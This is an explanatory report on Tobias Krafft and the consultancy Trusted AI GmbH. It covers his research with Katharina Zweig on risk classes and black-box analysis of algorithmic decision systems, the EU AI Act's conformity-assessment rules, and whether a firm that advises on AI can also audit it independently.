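# Tobias Krafft, Trusted AI and the business of auditing algorithms

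## Who is behind Trusted AI, and what does it sell?

Trusted AI GmbH is a small German company that advises organisations on artificial intelligence. It is based in Otterbach, just outside Kaiserslautern in Rhineland-Palatinate. The person who has represented it in public is Tobias Krafft, a computer scientist who took his doctorate in Kaiserslautern under Katharina Zweig, one of Germany's best-known researchers on software used to judge people. The services that Krafft and his business partners have advertised are mostly help for firms that want to introduce AI, rather than the inspection of algorithms that the company's name and closeness to Zweig's research might suggest.

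### Software that judges people, and how to check it

Krafft and Zweig both study algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems. An ADM system is software that turns data about a person into a score or category, which someone then uses to make a decision about that person. Krafft (2019) gave two examples that most Germans know, the credit bureau SCHUFA and car insurance, in the workshop slides *Was kann „Künstliche Intelligenz“ (KI)* ("What can 'artificial intelligence' do").

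He spent more time on a harsher case from the United States, software that predicts whether a convicted person will offend again. The developers start with records of past offenders and already know which of them reoffended. The records include details such as age at first arrest, financial situation, and the number and type of earlier convictions. The computer gives each detail a weight, compares the resulting scores with what those people actually did, and adjusts the weights until the match is as close as possible. It then uses those weights to score new people.

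Krafft explained that if the software puts someone's risk at 40%, then of 100 people who look exactly like this one in the data, 40 will reoffend, but the score doesn't show which 40. He called scoring people this way algorithmic *Sippenhaftung*, the German word for punishing people for what their relatives have done.

One way to find out whether a system of this kind works tolerably well is a third-party audit, in which someone who neither made nor uses the system examines it against stated criteria. Auditing is easy to confuse with advising, because both involve interviewing staff, reading documentation and looking for faults. Suppose a bank scores its loan applicants. An auditor would test the scoring system against a criterion that the bank cannot change at will, such as a limit on how far the error rates for men and women may differ. The auditor would then report whether the system passes,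 in a form that a regulator or a customer can rely on. An adviser would start with what the bank wants to achieve, point out risks and suggest improvements, which the bank could accept or ignore. Even if the adviser is thorough and honest, people outside the bank learn nothing unless the bank chooses to tell them.

### Zweig, Krafft and the lab

Zweig, born in 1976, studied biochemistry and bioinformatics in Tübingen and worked on complex networks in Budapest and Heidelberg before moving to Kaiserslautern in 2012, according to *Prof. Dr. Katharina Anna Zweig*, a profile by London Speaker Bureau, which markets her talks. Her university, then called TU Kaiserslautern, merged with the Landau campus of a neighbouring university in 2023 and is now called RPTU. Zweig heads its Algorithm Accountability Lab and created its degree programme in socioinformatics, which deals with the effects of software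 on society. From 2018 to 2023 she also ran a project on ADM systems funded by the Volkswagen Foundation. In a newer project, which she describes in Trademas' *Team*, she and the psychologist Anja Achtziger are studying whether methods for explaining an AI system's output do what people expect of them.

She is at least as visible outside the university. In September 2018 she joined the German parliament's commission of inquiry on artificial intelligence, which was to recommend how society could use AI and limit its risks, as Wiley Industry News reported in *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018). That year she also shared the Theodor Heuss Medal with her co-founders of AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that scrutinises automated decisions. She received a national prize for science communication in 2019 and the Federal Cross of Merit in October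 2025. London Speaker Bureau also credits her with three bestsellers.

A reputation like this is worth money to any consultancy that can claim a connection to it. Clients have a reason to trust a firm they hear comes from Zweig's circle, so the exact nature of the connection matters.

Krafft's connection is well documented. The Algorithm Accountability Lab lists him as a former doctoral student. By spring 2019 he and Zweig had co-written work including a study for the federation of German consumer organisations on making algorithmic decisions transparent. Zweig then supervised his dissertation, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2024), on how outsiders can examine an ADM system whose workings they cannot see. The university accepted it on 9 October 2024.

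### The company's origin

Trusted AI existed, at least as a name, by 7 May 2019. Krafft taught a session that day at a legal-tech workshop in Königs Wusterhausen, near Berlin, and listed both TU Kaiserslautern and Trusted AI GmbH as affiliations on his title slide. He therefore represented the company more than five years before he finished his doctorate. A week later his supervisor, Zweig, gave a talk to a council on digital development and culture, *Fragen und Lösungen zur ethischen Digitalisierung* ("Questions and solutions for ethical digitalisation"). Her title slide listed only the university and the lab (Zweig, 2019).

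A GmbH is a German limited-liability company, and it exists as such only once the local court has entered it in the commercial register. If Krafft used the abbreviation correctly, the firm was registered by early May 2019. Implisense, a commercial directory of German companies, lists it under register number HRB 32678 at Kaiserslautern and puts it in the smallest size class, but gives no date of incorporation or share capital. It identifies the firm's two contacts only by their initials, T. K. and W. Z. The first set fits Krafft, but the second does not fit Katharina Zweig. Implisense does not define "contact", which could mean a managing director or someone who answers enquiries.

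The directory entry therefore does not identify the founders. The commercial register should, since a GmbH must file its articles of association and a list of shareholders there.

Zweig's part in the company is equally unclear. Neither her agency's profile nor her biography on the project page mentions Trusted AI. This is weak evidence that she has little to do with the company, because the agency wrote its profile to sell talks and the project page is about research, so both could leave out a minor business role. Still, there is no documentary basis for calling her a founder, an owner or a director. Trusted AI can fairly be called a "spin-off" if the word means that a member of the lab took the lab's expertise into business. In the stricter sense, the university would hold shares in the company or license research to it, and neither the slides nor the directory entry shows any sign of that.

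### What the brochures offer

A series of short brochures from 2023 describes the services in the most detail. They list Krafft as one of three contacts, with an e-mail address at Trusted AI. The other two have addresses at CPC, a German consultancy for change management, which means getting employees to accept and use new ways of working. *Change Management in S/4HANA-Transformationen* (2023), CPC's white paper for companies moving to a newer generation of business software from SAP, shows the firm's general outlook. It argues that large technical projects often fail because managers forget the people who have to change their daily routines.

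CPC extended this idea to a new kind of software with the AI brochures. The consultants arranged the services along their "AI transformation framework", a sequence of phases that a client passes through. Finding uses for AI belongs to phase 2, checking a running project to phase 3, and a set of rules and training for staff to phase 4.

*Ganzheitliches Entwickeln von KI Use Cases* ("Holistic development of AI use cases") describes the phase 2 service, a five-step process for companies that want to use AI but do not yet know what for.

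1. The consultants take stock of the company's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and risks. From these they work out which business processes are critical and whose interests they need to consider.
2. They assess what the company has to work with. They count technology, expertise and budget here, and also the attitude of key people towards AI. At this point they draw on the results of a separate "360° Readiness Assessment", which presumably comes earlier in the framework.
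3. They hold a brainstorming with the departments concerned and with central functions such as senior management, after an opening talk on what AI systems can and cannot do. The client receives concrete use cases and recommendations, and decides which of them to pursue.
4. They accompany a feasibility study of the best ideas and identify where the company has to act, under five headings: technology and processes, ethics, company culture, law, and what they call systemic aspects.
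5. They plan the project with the client. This covers how to steer it, how to involve the most important groups, and what communication and training employees will need.

In phase 3 the same three contacts offer *KI Projekt Check Up*, the service closest to an audit. The consultants examine the progress of a client's AI project, its AI systems and processes, the assumptions behind it, and the measures meant to win employees' support. To do this, they interview the project team and other stakeholders using a catalogue of questions. These cover technology, ethics, law and data protection, and whether the company has involved its works council, the elected body that represents employees in German firms.

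The consultants also use two instruments from change management. In the sponsor assessment, they examine whether the people whose backing the project needs are motivated and able to play their part. In the "adapter readiness assessment", they examine how disruptive the affected groups expect the change to be and how willing they are to adapt. The consultants then use all their findings to develop measures to solve existing problems and avoid the risks they have identified.

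Much of this, including the questions about discrimination and data protection, would be useful in an audit too. But the consultants explain the purpose of the check-up entirely from the client's side. They warn that neglecting employees leads to resistance and inefficiency, neglecting ethics damages the company's reputation, and neglecting the law brings trouble with the courts and the media. They describe no test in which someone feeds cases into the AI system and compares the error rates for different groups. They set no threshold that a project could fail to reach, and they mention neither a certificate nor a published report. The check-up is meant to make the project succeed. The consultants say they examine and optimise it ("untersucht und optimiert"), whereas an auditor would only examine it.

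The check-up is also the service for which the consultants name the EU's AI Act as one of the rules a project has to follow. The EU had not yet adopted the Act in 2023, so a client then would have been preparing for future duties. The consultants do not explain which parts of the Act they cover, or whether they would help a client classify a system under it or draw up the documents it requires.

The third brochure with Krafft as a contact, CPC's *GPT Führerschein* ("GPT driving licence", 2023), advertises a package for companies whose employees use language models such as ChatGPT. The consultants train staff in what to watch for and help the client introduce a policy for responsible use, but they do not test any AI system. They advertise the package as a way to reduce legal risk.

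The consultants write "we" throughout, so it is unclear how CPC and Trusted AI divided the work. They describe the assessments of sponsors and staff as part of their change-management toolkit, which suggests that CPC handled them. The technical and ethical questions, and the opening talk on the limits of AI, would better suit Krafft's background. The phases are not kept separate, so the same team could help a company choose an AI project in phase 2 and then examine that project in phase 3.

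### What the company has shown that it does

The brochures for the use cases and the check-up contain no client names or completed cases, so they show what Trusted AI offered but not whether anyone bought it. Implisense reports that public sources mention Trusted AI most often together with algorithms, workshops and development, but it does not guarantee that this list is complete or correct. The list does not include audits, certification or support with the AI Act. The brochures are also three years old, and the company may have changed what it sells since then.

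For the workshop in Königs Wusterhausen, the teaching material itself survives. Krafft had his audience, presumably mostly lawyers, train a machine-learning system by hand. He showed them a chart of coloured faces representing criminals and innocent citizens, arranged by their levels of two invented substances. The participants were to lay a wooden skewer across the chart to separate the two groups as well as possible, then glue it down. The result was a support vector machine, a standard method that sorts cases by drawing a boundary between them. A new person, "Frau Müller", then counted as criminal or innocent depending on which side of the skewer she fell.

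The exercise makes a technical subject easy to grasp without falsifying it. In Krafft's example, every position of the skewer produces errors, and moving it either lets more criminals go undetected or brings more innocent people under suspicion. He told the participants that society has to decide which error is worse, because the computer cannot. He then split the faces into men and women. A separate skewer for each sex divided the criminals from the innocent without error. With one skewer for everybody, two female criminals passed as innocent and two innocent people counted as criminals, to the disadvantage of the men. Hiding a person's sex from the software therefore does not by itself prevent discrimination. Towards the end, Krafft discussed which systems need strict control and showed the risk matrix, a chart that sorts uses of ADM systems by the damage they can do.

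For a company that wants to make clients wary of bad software, this is good teaching, and it is the clearest example of work done under Trusted AI's name. But the company's share in it is uncertain, because Krafft also put the university on the title slide and did not say which of the two he was speaking for or who paid for the morning's teaching.

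## How does Krafft think algorithms should be checked, and by whom?

Krafft thinks that how much checking an ADM system needs should depend on how much damage it can do where people use it. Many systems would then need no ongoing supervision, some would need inspectors with access to the code and training data, and a few should not run at all. He and Zweig worked this out in a risk matrix, which they published in January 2019 in their study for the consumer federation, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv). Krafft showed the matrix to his audience in Königs Wusterhausen that May.

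Krafft and Zweig (2019), in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, argued that inspecting every system with the same rigour would tie up people and money in the state and in companies and hold back innovation. They also separated two demands that are often confused in public debate. *Transparenz* means that the operator discloses something, such as where the training data came from. *Nachvollziehbarkeit*, roughly verifiability, means that an inspector can check whether the disclosure is true, which in this example requires access to the data.

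### The two axes of the risk matrix

The horizontal axis of the matrix shows how much harm wrong decisions can do. The estimate adds the harm to all the individuals affected and any further harm to society as a whole. For example, when an upload filter, which screens posts for copyright breaches, wrongly blocks a comment, it does little harm to the person who wrote it. But if every large platform runs a filter that blocks too much, the result could amount to censorship of the internet. With credit scores, both kinds of harm are large, because a family may lose the chance to build a house and banks that trust inflated scores may eventually stop lending.

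The vertical axis shows the chance of getting a second assessment. In *Black-Box-Analyse-Methoden*, a set of slides from the same month, Zweig listed what this depends on: the number of providers, the ease of switching between them, the means of contesting a result, and review by humans. A monopoly can therefore score reasonably well on this axis. In 2019, for example, computers checked income tax returns in some German states. Taxpayers cannot switch to another tax office, but anyone who objects gets a human official.

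Shopping recommendations are in the top left corner because they do little harm and customers can easily switch to another shop. Krafft and Zweig put China's citizen score in the bottom right corner, expecting it to be introduced as a single national score from 2020. They conceded that the Chinese government would place it much further to the left, because it would see great benefits in the score. Their answer to such disagreements was a workshop in which all the important parties place a system together and come to largely agree.

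Placing a system in the matrix is the weakest part of the scheme. The position determines what the operator has to disclose, so an operator who takes part in the workshop has an incentive to argue for a lower one, and the report has no rule for what happens if the participants can't agree. It does have a useful default, which is that assessors should assume the worst case when little is known about a system. An operator who wants a lower rating then has to disclose more information.

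Testing the software alone can also miss some harms. Airlines use algorithms to assign seats, and in a survey 35% of Ryanair passengers who had not paid extra sat apart from their group, compared with an average of 18% across airlines. The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, examined evacuations and found that separated family members move towards one another, sometimes against the flow to the exits, which can slow everybody down. Krafft and Zweig concluded that seat assignment needs permanent monitoring. They call this kind of study, which includes the people around a system and how they react to it, a socioinformatic analysis.

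### One technique in four classes

Krafft and Zweig divided the matrix into five regulation classes, numbered 0 to 4. The duties accumulate, so an operator in class 3 must also meet those of classes 1 and 2. To show that the class depends on the use and not on the technique, they placed different uses of one technique, recommendation systems, in the matrix. These systems select and sort what to show a person next, based on what that person and similar people have done before.

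| Class | Example | What the class adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adverts for clothes | No standing duties; an investigation afterwards if there is a suspicion |
| 1 | Web search with little personalisation | Operators name the quality measure and the learning method, describe how the system enters into the decision, and provide an interface for black-box tests |
| 2 | Adverts for jobs | Operators name the training and input data, and supply results from which inspectors can recalculate the stated quality |
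| 3 | Election adverts | Inspectors get the training data and the means to check the learning process; operators may use only explainable methods |
| 4 | Possibly adverts for medical services | No learning system, unless a sufficiently large overall benefit can be proved |

A bad costume suggestion harms nobody, and the customer can shop elsewhere. But if one group of customers seems to see much more expensive clothes than another, investigators would compare the average prices shown to the two groups and check whether chance could explain the difference. If it could not, the system might move to a higher class.

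Krafft and Zweig's rule of thumb was that a system belongs in at least class 1 if it takes part in a social decision process that is subject to legal requirements. They put Google's search engine in this class, but only for one-sided political information and only while Google personalised its results very little. Google already met some of the duties, having published a guide of more than 150 pages on how its human raters judge search results. But it kept the ratings to itself and disclosed almost nothing about its learning method.

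Software that chooses who sees which job adverts can discriminate illegally, for instance by showing certain vacancies only to young people. Inspectors who know which inputs the system uses can check for age and sex, and also for proxies, which are harmless-looking data that reveal the same information. For example, what someone buys at the chemist's often reveals their sex. StepStone, a large job site, had published neither its inputs nor its quality measure when Krafft and Zweig looked.

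Election adverts are a harder case. German broadcasting law gives competing parties access to airtime, and software that chooses which voter sees which advert could favour one party without anyone intending it. Black-box tests support only statistical statements about how a system will behave, and Krafft and Zweig thought this too little for class 3. They thought inspectors should be able to repeat the training with the original data and settings, or else read a certified copy of the code, including the training code. But even code can be useless if nobody can run it. The tax software France released in 2017 had over 17,000 variables and was written in a home-made language called "m". It came with no program to translate that language for a computer, so volunteers at a hackathon had to build one.

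The most demanding requirement in class 3 is to use only explainable methods. Krafft and Zweig counted simple regressions and single decision trees among these and, based on the research at the time, excluded neural networks. Google's engineers had described using neural networks for YouTube's recommendations as early as 2016. An operator in class 3 would therefore often have to replace its system, because better documentation would not meet the requirement.

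### Testing Google from the outside

Google's placement in class 1 depends on an earlier study Krafft did with Zweig and another colleague. The study is also the best illustration of black-box analysis, in which investigators see what goes into a system and what comes out but nothing in between. Krafft and co-authors later divided this kind of analysis into five steps: getting access, collecting data, cleaning them, analysing them, and communicating the results.

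They wanted to test the idea of the filter bubble, which the American activist Eli Pariser had made famous in 2011. Pariser feared that personalised services would show people only what fits their existing views, until different groups no longer shared the same facts. For this to happen through a search engine, two people who type in the same words must get substantially different results. The difference has to come from their profiles, so the investigators needed to run the searches in real people's browsers rather than on their own computers.

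Krafft, Gamer and Zweig therefore asked the public to donate search results before the German federal election of 24 September 2017 (*What did you see?*, 2018). Six state media authorities commissioned the project, AlgorithmWatch helped to run it, and the news site Spiegel Online publicised it. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in 4,384 times. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians and sent the first page of results to a server.

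When cleaning the data, the investigators threw out 34% of the links from the ordinary search and 41% of those from Google News, because the first version for the Firefox browser had given all its users the same identification number. They also removed lists that consisted mostly of foreign-language sites. After both steps, 1,705 users remained for the ordinary search and 1,550 for Google News.

The analysis counts the links shared by two donors who searched for the same name at the same time, then averages this count over all such pairs. Subtracting that average from the average list length gives the number of links that could be due to personalisation. For Angela Merkel, the lists had 9.02 links on average, of which two donors shared 7.88, so only 1.14 links could have depended on who was searching. Across the nine politicians, the difference ranged from about 1.1 to 1.9 links.

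The figure was larger for the parties, between 2.0 and 3.7 links, but much of this came from geography. People searching for the Greens in Hamburg and Stuttgart, for example, will each see the website of a local branch. When Krafft and colleagues removed links that clearly named a place, the figure for the Greens fell from 3.1 to 1.0. For the CSU, the Bavarian conservatives, it fell only from 3.7 to 3.4. The researchers suggested that few Bavarians had taken part because of the summer holidays, and recommended examining the content more closely.

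These remainders are upper limits on personalisation, since two lists can also differ for reasons unrelated to a user's profile. The finding of little personalisation is therefore fairly strong for the people and search terms in the study, but weaker for everyone else. The data donors were volunteers, many of whom had presumably read about the project on a news site, and Krafft and colleagues acknowledged that the donors might not be representative. They assumed that a representative group would give much the same result, but had no way to check. They also tested only names, and the finding might not hold for searches for contested claims about immigration or vaccines.

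The search result lists that differed most from the rest often belonged to people whom Google seemed to treat as foreigners. A user in France who searched for "AfD", the German far-right party, also got French organisations with the same initials. Krafft and colleagues saw signs of a stable filter bubble in this pattern and called for further study. But the data cleaning removed many of these lists from the averages because most of the sites in them were not German.

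In the vzbv report a few weeks later, Krafft and Zweig wrote that they had proved Google's personalisation too low to produce Pariser's effect, which is a stronger claim than a volunteer sample can support. They added that the harm stays low only as long as black-box analyses keep confirming the result for representative users and many kinds of search. They rated Facebook's news feed class 2 because technical obstacles and data protection made a similar study of it almost impossible.

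Outsiders can check some systems by much simpler means than a data donation. Krafft and Zweig's *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* ("How society can put algorithmic decisions to the test") discusses the data donation alongside software that predicts reoffending. To check such software, outsiders need only its predictions and a record of what the people did afterwards. For COMPAS, a program used by American courts and prisons, Krafft had calculated that about 80% of the people rated a high risk for violent reoffending did not commit another violent offence. A search engine can't be checked this way, because nobody can say what the right list of results for "Angela Merkel" would have been.

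### A method for people who are not computer scientists

The data donation needed programmers, a server and a media partner. A patients' association that suspects a health platform of misleading its members usually has none of these. In his dissertation, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, Krafft therefore developed a process model that guides experts in other fields through investigating a system from the outside. He intended it for patient and consumer advocates, charities, regulators, and researchers in the social sciences and biomedicine. What they can find out depends on how much access they have to the system.

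Krafft developed and tested the model in several studies from different disciplines. It is meant to show, among other things, whether medical advertisements try to exploit the most susceptible people. He and Zweig had raised this concern in 2019, warning that personalised adverts for untested treatments could do great harm to people in a fragile state. Advertisers have no reason to reveal such targeting, and a patient cannot know which adverts others see, so detecting it would require comparing what many people are shown.

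Krafft discussed social, technical and legal limits of black-box analysis and concluded that it cannot overcome some of them by itself. He therefore made several political demands. Operators should provide suitable interfaces for investigations, which would have made the data donation far easier. The law should make clear that such analyses are allowed, since someone who sends automated queries to a platform may otherwise risk a dispute with its owner. The people whose data a system processes should have stronger rights. He also called for a "watchdog approach", in which someone monitors ADM systems continuously, so that people don't have to rely for years on one good result, like the one for Google in 2017.

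### Who should do the checking

In the vzbv report, Krafft and Zweig rejected the idea of an Algorithmen-TÜV, a body that would approve algorithms as Germany's technical inspection associations approve cars and machines. They argued that an ADM system, unlike other technical products, cannot be evaluated and cleared apart from the social setting in which it operates. Their main evidence is the recommendation system, because approving it in the abstract would mean approving it for both clothes and election adverts.

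Krafft and Zweig supported creating a public agency. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computer science society, had proposed one for ADM systems, and an expert council on consumer affairs had proposed a more general digital agency. Krafft and Zweig thought such an agency should mainly oversee the disclosure duties and carry out some of the inspections. Consumer organisations and specialised NGOs could carry out others. For class 3, they also considered requiring operators to register their systems with a state body. They left the question of who would get access to which interface to further workshops.

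Neither author was a neutral party to this division of labour. They were writing for a federation of consumer organisations, and Zweig had co-founded AlgorithmWatch, an NGO of the kind they recommended. Their advice could still be right, and the data donation had shown that an NGO and a university could do the work.

There is a good reply to the argument against the Algorithmen-TÜV. Nobody has to approve a system in the abstract. An auditor can examine it in one specified use and state that the verdict holds for that use only. Waltl and Becker, in *KI-Audit in der Arbeitswelt*, designed an audit along these lines for software that companies use to manage staff, as part of the research project ExamAI. They split an AI system into five levels:

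1. the setting and purpose of its use, including who has an interest in it and what they required of it;
2. its life cycle, from the rules the company sets for its software to further development and daily operation;
3. the ADM system as a whole;
4. the decision structure inside it, such as a trained model;
5. the individual decisions that come out.

In one of the project's seven typical cases, an employer wants software to rate applicants' personalities from their CVs. An auditor who follows this order examines the employer's purpose and the people affected before turning to the model. The audit therefore starts with the social setting, which Krafft and Zweig said an Algorithmen-TÜV would miss. The same software could pass if it is used to suggest training courses to existing staff but fail if it is used to reject applicants.

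The reply answers the objection as they stated it, but one of their own examples still poses a problem. YouTube plays suggested videos automatically, and an adult who dislikes one can stop it. But some parents put toddlers in front of the same feature, and the writer James Bridle found that these children were being led to strange, apparently machine-made videos that they were too young to turn off. YouTube had changed neither its software nor its data. An audit of video suggestions for teenagers and adults would have remained formally correct, even though the actual audience had changed. Waltl and Becker do consider change, and point out that companies may update a running system several times a day, but the audience can change without any update.

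An audit of a specified use is therefore possible, provided that it expires and somebody monitors the algorithm between audits. TÜV approval for cars also expires, and most cars in Germany have to be inspected again every two years. An audit under these conditions is fairly close to the continuous monitoring that Krafft himself calls for.

The argument also concerns what an inspector can approve, and leaves open who employs the inspector. A state agency would face the toddler problem just as a private firm would. The rejection of an Algorithmen-TÜV is therefore not a rejection of commercial auditors, whom Krafft and Zweig neither proposed nor ruled out. They wrote warmly of a market of competing ADM systems. If consumers can easily switch to another shop's recommendations, the state has less to inspect. They did not discuss competition between auditors.

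Krafft's view on this did not change in his later work. Between the vzbv report and the dissertation, he shifted his emphasis towards legal protection for investigators and help for people without technical training, but he still wanted to equip much the same groups: regulators, researchers and civil society. He is not known to have endorsed a commercial market for third-party audits in any interview, talk or article from 2020 to 2026, or to have given an opinion on how the AI Act divides assessments between companies and outside bodies. His work for Trusted AI is not evidence of his views on these questions, because a person can sell advice on AI without holding any particular view on who should audit it.

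## Can a company that advises on AI also audit it independently?

A company can sell both advice and audits, but it cannot independently audit a system that it helped to plan. The EU AI Act already applies this rule to the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. However, it requires an outside certifier for only some of these systems. For the others, a consultancy may offer a voluntary audit without meeting any of the Act's independence rules.

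### What the AI Act requires

Short of a ban, the EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a lift or a medical device. Others are because they serve a purpose in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, including biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The provider, the firm that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

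Who carries out the conformity assessment depends on the AI system, according to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 43* of the EU AI Act. An outside assessor must be a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the task.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied officially recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
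| The other seven areas of Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. It did so in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

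Providers that assess themselves follow a procedure called internal control, which is reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The lawyers Anderl and Ciarnau (2026), in *Hochrisiko-KI in der Bonitätsbewertung, HR, Biometrie und kritischen Infrastruktur*, point out that this mark is the provider's own statement, not a certificate. An identification number next to the mark means that an outside body took part.

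A bank that commissions software to score its loan applicants would therefore assess that software itself. Outside control comes mainly afterwards, from market surveillance. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), has had this task since 29 July 2026 for areas such as staff management and education, while the financial supervisor BaFin covers banks. The European Commission may extend outside assessment to more of Annex III, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

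### The limits on consultancy

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its managers and assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. The wording does not limit this to the systems they assess, so helping a different client to design one would also be a breach. They also may not do anything that could compromise their judgement in the assessments for which they are notified. This applies in particular to consultancy services. Some advice might still be allowed, such as a general course on chatbots, because this rule concerns conflicts with the body's own assessment work.

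No public source shows that Trusted AI is a notified body or has applied to become one. This is weak evidence about its ambitions, because the system is still new. In May 2026 Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation under the Act might not begin until early 2027. Germany has since assigned responsibility for designation in its *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). For biometric systems, the national accreditation body DAkkS assesses the applicants, and the federal office for information security authorises them for the time being. The authorisation can be temporary, conditional or revocable.

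Under Article 35 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies, so clients can check whether a firm is on it. A small consultancy would find the requirements for notified bodies demanding, because they include liability insurance and always having enough legal, technical and scientific staff available.

Without a designation, Trusted AI could still do much of the work that comes before a conformity assessment, such as helping a client decide whether a system is high-risk, set up quality management, write the documentation and run tests. But it could not issue the certificate that a biometric system may need. It also could not take over the provider's responsibility for a hiring tool or a credit score, because the provider has to sign the declaration.

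The company could also issue a voluntary certificate. In *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, a white paper written before the Act was adopted, Kutz, Göbels and colleagues define certification as a third party's confirmation that a system meets certain requirements. They allow these requirements to be private, and accept that a voluntary label may be called a certificate if independent third parties do the checking. They also interviewed eight specialists in AI applications from different industries, and concluded that companies need several kinds of help on the way to certification, including individual advice and practical tools. These interviews suggest why a firm might want to sell preparation and certification together, though eight are too few to measure the market.

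### Four threats to independence

The most familiar threat to an auditor's independence is that the client pays. An auditor who fails a system may lose the next contract. This can influence the result without any bribery, if the auditor gives the client the benefit of the doubt in a few borderline cases. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. The rules on consultancy do not remove this problem, because a provider of a biometric system may generally choose any notified body and so has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

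The client can also decide what the audit covers. A bank might ask for a check on whether its software makes more errors for women than for men, but leave out age and nationality. The report could be entirely accurate and still give readers too favourable an impression of the software.

A third threat is that the client decides which documents the auditor sees, whom the auditor can interview and often which data the auditor can use for tests. This can distort a result even if nobody means to hide anything. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes mistakes that came up in audits of AI systems for the Austrian inspection group TÜV Austria. One was data leakage, in which information from the test cases gets into the training. The system then scores well on cases it has in effect been trained on, so the auditor learns little about how it will treat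 new people.

Self-review, in which assessors judge work they helped to produce, is the most relevant threat to a consultancy's independence. It would remain even if an unrelated party paid for the audit, the law fixed its scope and the auditor had access to everything.

In the 2023 brochures from CPC and Trusted AI, the same three contacts offered to develop a client's AI use case and, in a later phase, to check the project. Suppose an employer buys both services. In the first phase, the consultants recommend software that ranks job applicants, and the feasibility study they accompany concludes that the company has enough data on past hires. During the check-up, they examine the assumptions behind the project, including this conclusion. If the data turn out to describe mostly men, the consultants have to tell the client that they themselves missed something important.

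Honest consultants who audit a project they advised on might well report a fault they missed the first time. But they might also miss it again, because they would bring the same ideas to the audit. An outsider who reads a favourable report cannot tell whether the project was sound or the consultants overlooked the same fault twice.

This question concerns how the services fit together and is not evidence of misconduct. No known client bought both services, and the consultants did not advertise the check-up as an independent audit. It could be very useful as an internal review, since people who know a project's history can often find its problems faster. But the employer would mislead its works council or rejected applicants if it presented the result to them as an independent assessment.

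### How consultants can reply

Consultants can argue that an adviser needs inside access and that outsiders would see less. Krafft's work partly supports this, since he and Zweig wanted inspectors to have inside access to systems such as those for election adverts. A project team may also talk more openly to someone who is there to help.

But a person can have inside access without being an adviser. When a notified body examines a biometric system, Annex VII of the Act gives it access to the training and test data, and lets it run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. The AI researcher Kristian Kersting suggested something similar in *Who will check the AI checking system?*, an interview with Börsen-Zeitung. A public or private body could look at everything and pass on only its certificate, much as auditors do with company accounts, so the company would keep its trade secrets.

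Another reply is that advice is not certification. This is correct, and everything Trusted AI is known to have offered was advice. A consultant who promises only to improve a project does not need to be independent of it, just as a tax adviser does not need to be independent of the taxpayer. But the reply no longer holds once somebody uses the consultant's report as proof for people outside the company.

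Consultants can also separate the two roles and disclose any connection between them. A large firm could give the audit to people who had no part in the advice, although both teams would still work for the same owners. This would be harder for a company as small as Trusted AI, which might have nobody else with the expertise to audit a client Krafft had advised. Sending that client to another auditor would be simpler. Disclosure takes little effort and is useful, but readers who learn of a conflict still don't know how far it has affected the findings.

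Strict separation can also put small firms at a disadvantage. Kersting warned that the AI Act should not merely create new income for firms like KPMG, EY and Deloitte. A small firm with real expertise may not find enough audit work to give up advising, while a large one can turn down a few consulting contracts. This is a good argument for making it affordable for small firms to offer independent audits, but a firm that reviews its own work is still not independent.

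### What has worked elsewhere

Some of the best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from Gujarat, India. The state required certain polluting plants to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the environmental regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

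They left about half the plants under the old rules. For the others they made several changes at once:

- They assigned the auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other inspectors to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the biggest polluters cut the most.

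These results are strong evidence that the client's power to choose and pay its auditor can corrupt an audit, and that a regulator can reduce the problem. This should carry over to AI, because a software company has the same reason as a factory to prefer a lenient auditor. We can learn less from the experiment about which change matters most, because the researchers introduced several together. They also didn't test what happens when auditors review their own advice.

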